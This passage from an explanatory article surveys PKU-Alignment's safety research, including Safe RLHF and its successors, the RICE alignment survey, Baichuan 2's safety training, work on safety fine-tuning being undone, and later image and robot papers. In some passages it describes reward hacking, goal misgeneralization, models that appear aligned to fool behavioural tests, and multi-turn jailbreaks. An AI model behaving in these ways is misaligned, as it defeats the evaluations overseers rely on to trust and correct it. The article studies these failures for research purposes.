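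The BeaverTails test with 14 harm classifiers supports the same conclusion. Using the highest of the 14 probabilities as the cost worked better than using their mean, which won only 69.43% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 59.07% on harmlessness. Ji and colleagues suggest the mean did worse because the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. An answer with one serious violation can be more harmful than an answer with three minor ones.

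These results are stronger evidence for the combined loss than the reward-shaping runs are for the moving multiplier, because the BeaverTails test changed only the source of the cost.

### Limits and later answers

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only for single-turn conversations, used a base model that Llama 2 had already overtaken, and spent a lot of money. They recommend adding checks before and after the model answers, as well as training. All their results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. Later papers address several of the method's weaknesses, but none of the four discussed here tests a language model with more than 8 billion parameters.

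**The limit is not guaranteed to hold.** Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) propose two safeguards against this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, they add a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to the average, so the average itself has to be below the real limit. Afterwards, they test the model on prompts kept out of training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

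Under the new method's theorem, the chance of returning a model over the limit is at most δ, a number the user chooses. With δ set to 0.1, none of 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned an unsafe model. In a single trial at each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost. At 90% confidence, the four answers with costs of −3, −3, −3 and +6 have an upper bound of about 2.9, so they now fail. But 400 answers in the same proportions have a bound of about −0.5, because more data reduces the uncertainty about the average. They pass even though 100 of them are harmful.

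A second difficulty is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety-label terms. A cost of 0 therefore need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, so it isn't clear what a limit of 0 means in their experiments. The theorem would apply equally well to a cost model trained with the labels.

**Rare but severe harm.** In December 2025, Zhang, Li and colleagues, including Yaodong Yang of PKU-Alignment, addressed the problem of averages more directly in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*. Their method, RSA, uses risk measures that give bad outcomes extra weight. One of these, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst share of outcomes. For the four answers above, the worst quarter has a cost of +6, and careful refusals among the other three can't lower it. RSA applies such measures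 at each word as the model writes, whereas this example applies them to finished answers.

A theorem shows that each update in an idealized version of the algorithm keeps the cost within its limit and never lowers the reward. The practical version instead trains one model for helpfulness, trains that model further for safety with a fixed and deliberately large multiplier, and then averages the two models' parameters.

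When DeepSeek-R1 judged each model against Alpaca-7B, RSA did better overall than the three Beaver models, and its harmlessness scores varied less than those of Beaver-v3. Since RSA's practical version has no moving multiplier, this is some evidence that a good balance doesn't depend on one. It is weaker evidence about rare harm, because the safety test had only 83 prompts, about ten in each of eight categories, and a failure that happens once in a thousand answers would probably not appear.

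Zhang and colleagues also criticize Safe RLHF for "exaggerated safety", meaning answers that are harmless but unhelpful. They tested RSA on R-Judge, a benchmark of multi-turn interactions, where it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's F1 score, which balances missed risks against false alarms, from 56% to 69%. They did not run Safe RLHF on that benchmark.

**Dependence on learned scores.** A language model can exploit the mistakes of its reward and cost models, and Safe RLHF was published without a proof of how fast it converges. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method* addresses both problems. In one of its two algorithms, people compare answers from the current model with answers from a slightly altered copy. The algorithm inverts the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much better the copy is from the share of people who prefer it, then adjusts the model accordingly.

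For the faster algorithm, the paper proves that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, apart from errors due to having too few judges or cutting conversations short. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many updates. The algorithm needs comparisons for every combination of state and action. That was manageable in the paper's only experiment, an artificial problem with 10 states and 4 actions, but a language model has far too many combinations.

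**Unsafe models during training.** A multiplier rises only after the model has violated the constraint. This matters if people see or use the model while it is still learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a barrier, adding the logarithm of the remaining safety margin to the reward. The logarithm is 0 when the margin is 1, about −2.3 at 0.1 and about −4.6 at 0.01, so the penalty grows without limit as the model approaches the boundary. The method also adjusts the step size so that no single update uses up more than half of the remaining margin.

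Under the paper's assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every model used in training stays within the limits, including the altered copies that people compare. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, none of the new method's models broke the limit, while the comparison method, the slower algorithm from *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method*, broke it in 43.5% of updates. But staying safe during training meant a smaller gain in helpfulness, which rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 under the comparison method.

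The test was small, with only eight adjustable parameters and simulated judges. The proof also requires a starting model that already meets the limit, which Alpaca-7B might not have done, since more than half of its answers were judged harmful. "Safe" again describes a model's average behaviour, so a model that never breaks the limit can still give harmful answers.

### The safe-rlhf code

Dai and colleagues released the data and training code for all three rounds in a repository called safe-rlhf. The code covers the reward model, the cost model and the final reinforcement learning. The published runs all used LLaMA-7B, with prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The method is demanding to run because it needs the language model, its frozen copy and the two scoring models at once, all the same size, plus networks that estimate future reward and cost.

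Other researchers have continued to use the group's releases. Chittepu and colleagues took test prompts from the repository, and Zhang and colleagues downloaded the three Beaver models to compare with their own. Chen and colleagues used the Beaver reward and cost models to simulate human judges, so any mistakes in those models carry over into the study's results.

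## The group's stated approach to alignment, 2023 to 2026

PKU-Alignment publishes its data and code as a matter of principle. The motto on its GitHub page is "Loves Sharing and Open-Source, Making AI Safer." On that page, the group describes large language models as having immense potential but significant risks, and says it focuses on techniques that make them safer and less toxic. It has posted 51 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

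On its website, which survives in a mirrored copy, the PKU-Alignment Group describes its mission more broadly, as keeping AI systems "consistently aligned with human goals". The group is part of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab (PAIR Lab), which Yang leads. According to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile for a Singapore government conference, the lab works on decision making, strategic interactions and value alignment for artificial general intelligence.

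Toxicity is fairly easy to track because annotators can count harmful answers. But researchers have to decide what staying aligned with human goals would involve before they can check whether a system does so.

### The four aims of RICE

The group's most detailed answer is a survey of alignment research from October 2023, the same month as Safe RLHF. Its authors come from five universities and include Yang and several others who worked on Safe RLHF, but not Sun. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. They break this into four aims, abbreviated as RICE:

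- Robustness means that the system works reliably in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack.
- Interpretability means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions, and that it doesn't conceal its reasoning.
- Controllability means that people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality means that the system respects moral and social norms.

Ji and colleagues match research methods to these aims in a table. They list controllability and ethicality as the main aims of RLHF and robustness as a secondary one, and they leave interpretability blank.

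Ethicality fits best because a harmlessness label is a moral judgement. But according to the survey, annotators' cultural backgrounds can bias the data, and a single reward model may not capture the values of a diverse society. Collecting separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't solve this, because the cost model still learns one score for everybody, even if people disagree about what is harmful.

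The rating for controllability looks generous. Human comparisons give people a way to direct a model's behaviour, but the BeaverTails annotators judged answers to questions, so their labels don't show whether a model would accept correction or resist being switched off. The red-teaming between rounds of Safe RLHF should improve robustness, though mainly against the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

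The gap in interpretability matters because a cost model returns a number without an explanation. Ji and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can fail if a model is dishonest or has learned to appear aligned. A model that avoids harm could give the same answer, and get the same cost, as one that has only learned what evaluators want.

Better scores wouldn't remove every problem either. The survey separates reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed score, from goal misgeneralization, in which it learns the wrong goal even though the score was right. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to run to the end of the level and often ignored the coin when researchers moved it. For these reasons, the survey treats training as only half of alignment. The other half is checking trained systems, including their inner workings, and governing their use.

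Peking University's innovation centre in Shanghai lists RICE, BeaverTails and Safe RLHF among the achievements of Yang's team. It also lists the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard, but the survey credits that standard to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues.

### Baichuan 2

The group had a chance to work on a commercial model before it published either the survey or Safe RLHF. In September 2023, the Chinese company Baichuan released models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2.6 trillion tokens. The report on the models, *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), lists seven authors from Peking University: Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang, Xuehai Pan, Mickel Liu, Juntao Dai, Sun and Yaodong Yang. It doesn't state who did which part. *Yaodong Yang*, the Berggruen Institute's profile of its former fellow, credits him with leading the model's alignment and open-source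 work, but this doesn't establish what Sun did.

Safety work began with the pretraining data. The developers filtered out violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech. They also collected several million Chinese and English web pages on subjects such as law, policy and traditional virtues, and increased their share of the training data.

For the chat models, ten annotators with experience in internet security wrote the first safety prompts, covering six types of attack and more than 100 categories of values. They also guided 50 contractors, who then attacked an early version of the model and produced 200,000 prompts. The developers first used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to fix specific weaknesses. They then ran proximal policy optimization (PPO) with a reward model that combined helpfulness and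 harmlessness.

Baichuan 2 doesn't appear to have used the method that Dai and colleagues published a month later. The Baichuan 2 report mentions no cost model, limit or Lagrange multiplier, and doesn't explain how the reward model combined the two aims. It includes a plot in which harmlessness improved substantially after safety training while helpfulness stayed about the same.

Baichuan 2's developers built a test inspired by BeaverTails to compare their model with other chat models. Annotators wrote 1,400 examples in seven categories, and the team expanded these to 70,000 using a language model. Baichuan 2-13B-Chat had an average safety score of 97.50%, compared with 92.25% for Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model.

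Almost all of this lead comes from one category, "sensitive topics", where Baichuan scored 87.10% and Llama 53.40%. The test was too easy to separate the two models on the other six categories, where Baichuan averaged about 99.1% and Llama about 98.7%. Countries differ on which topics are sensitive and what a safe answer looks like, so the lead may partly reflect how well each model fits Chinese norms.

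A second test used Toxigen, a dataset of statements about minority groups. Baichuan 2-13B scored 11.48 and Llama 2 13B scored 13.24, where lower is better. These were base models without chat training, so Baichuan's small advantage can't be due to RLHF, but it may have come from the filtered data.

### Why safety training may not last

Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, which also makes it easier for somebody else to fine-tune the model again. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, June 2024) proposed that language models are "elastic", meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The published version (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) won a best paper award at the ACL conference. Sun is not among its ten authors.

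The theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a dataset well can store it in less space, so compression measures how well the model fits the data. When a small amount of new training disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same value for every dataset

If a model had 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, its fit to the safety data would change about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

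The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It requires the data to follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation. It also treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, but in practice models are pretrained, then trained for safety, then fine-tuned further.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of training than forward to a later one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instruction data in three equal parts, saving a copy after each, then had the copies answer new prompts and trained them on each other's answers. The loss was 0.1589 when the second copy trained on the first copy's answers, a step backward, and 0.2018 when the first copy trained on the second copy's answers, a step forward.

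The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The same model's first comparison on BeaverTails gave 0.2730 against 0.2809. The two directions used different texts, so part of the gap could arise because the earlier copy's answers were easier to predict.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples from BeaverTails, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the answers with the Safe RLHF cost model. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training, and they ended up less safe than models trained on fewer safe examples. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

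These experiments used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how quickly a Safe RLHF model would revert. But nothing in Safe RLHF would prevent a model from reverting, because the constraint applies only while the Lagrange multiplier is part of training, and anyone who fine-tunes the finished model can leave the multiplier out.

This creates a problem for a group that favours open release, because people who download a model's parameters can retrain it. Ji and colleagues call open-sourcing a "double-edged sword" because it helps outsiders find weaknesses but also makes misuse easier. They suggest cleaning the pretraining data, as Baichuan did, though they note that this is expensive. They also call for training methods that change models more deeply, but don't provide one.

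### From text to images

The group continued to use constraints in its later work. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that answer questions about images. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Sun is not one of its 16 authors.

Images can make an otherwise mild question dangerous. On the paper's new dataset, BeaverTails-V, the model Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the questions without their images and 27.6% with them. The researchers kept the separate preferences and the two scoring models from BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, but they capped the multiplier because letting it rise freely could make the model collapse. They call this cap a "budget bound".

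The ceiling makes training more stable but weakens the constraint. The robot in the earlier example needed a multiplier of 4 to slow to its speed limit of 3. With the multiplier capped at 3, it would settle at a speed of 3.5, above the limit, however long it trained. In the training run that Ji and colleagues describe, the multiplier quickly hit the ceiling and stayed there for a while, during which the method was equivalent to reward shaping. The multiplier later fell to zero as the model became safer.

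The main result is a 34.2% improvement in safety and a 34.3% improvement in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o. These figures seem to be relative to the 50% win rate expected of two equal models. For example, the trained version of LLaVA-1.6-7B won about 67% of comparisons with the original on each measure, averaged over five tests.

Training for safety alone could produce much safer answers than Safe RLHF-V. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 95.7% of safety comparisons after PPO with only the safety preferences, but 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V. This follows from treating harmlessness as a constraint, because training stops pushing a model to become safer once it meets the limit.

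### From images to robots

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the constraint to robots again. They trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The model learned to find, pick up and fetch objects in simulated homes. The paper also appeared at NeurIPS 2025, and its seven authors include Ji, Dai and Yang but not Sun.

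The simulator measures the cost, as in Safety-Gymnasium. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues gave the robot a cost of 1 if it moved or turned one unrelated object too far and 2 if it disturbed more than one. A separate constraint covered damage to the robot, for instance from repeated collisions with walls.

*SafeVLA* compares its method with FLaRe, which trains robots for task success without a safety cost. On the project page, a robot without safety training is told to fetch a bowl. It shoves a cooler, scatters billiard balls across the floor and repeatedly hits a drawer with its arm, but it completes the task, so the run would score well under a reward for success alone.

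SafeVLA reduced the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with FLaRe and raised the success rate by 3.85%. This is good evidence that robots can learn to avoid damage without becoming useless, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence that a Lagrange multiplier is the best way to teach them, because FLaRe was not designed for safety.

*VLSA*, a December 2025 paper by other researchers, criticizes the approach on the grounds that reinforcement learning usually makes safety a soft objective and has no explicit way to enforce a boundary once the robot is running. It therefore proposes a safety layer that works at that stage and needs no further training.

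*ShieldVLA* (September 2026) keeps safety in training but replaces the trade-off between reward and cost. It estimates which states are safe, maximizes reward inside that region and concentrates on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, its safety costs were on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its task success rate was 0.13 higher. Because both methods were designed for safety, this comparison is stronger evidence against relying on average costs than the one in the SafeVLA paper was for it.

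### Agents, conversations and culture in 2026

The ACL Anthology's author page for Yaodong Yang lists several 2026 papers on problems outside the original Safe RLHF experiments. Sun is not an author of any of them.

Two of the group's papers concern protections around a model. One of them, *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), addresses agents that use outside tools and may gain more power than a task requires. The software predicts the consequences of giving an agent a tool, withholds dangerous tools and can intervene if something still goes wrong. This serves controllability more directly than preference training does, because it restricts what the agent can do regardless of what it has learned.

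Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMT*, tested 17 models on harmful conversations that included images. Attacks succeeded more often as conversations grew longer, so safety results from single questions, including those for the Beaver models, may not hold in longer conversations. A moderator that looks for harmful intent across the conversation and gives the model safety rules reduced successful attacks more than existing filters did.

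In *When Slower Isn't Truer*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason at length were more likely than faster ones to invent plausible details when an image was incomplete or misleading. A long explanation can therefore make a false answer look better supported, which limits how far people can rely on a model's written reasoning to interpret it.

The group has also returned to the question of whose values a model should follow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate guidelines across cultures, seeking terms that each could accept without giving up its own position. Fine-tuning on these negotiations reduced a measure of cultural distance by up to 95.53%, though members of the cultures concerned did not take part in the negotiations. Still, the method represents disagreement about values, which a single cost score can't do.
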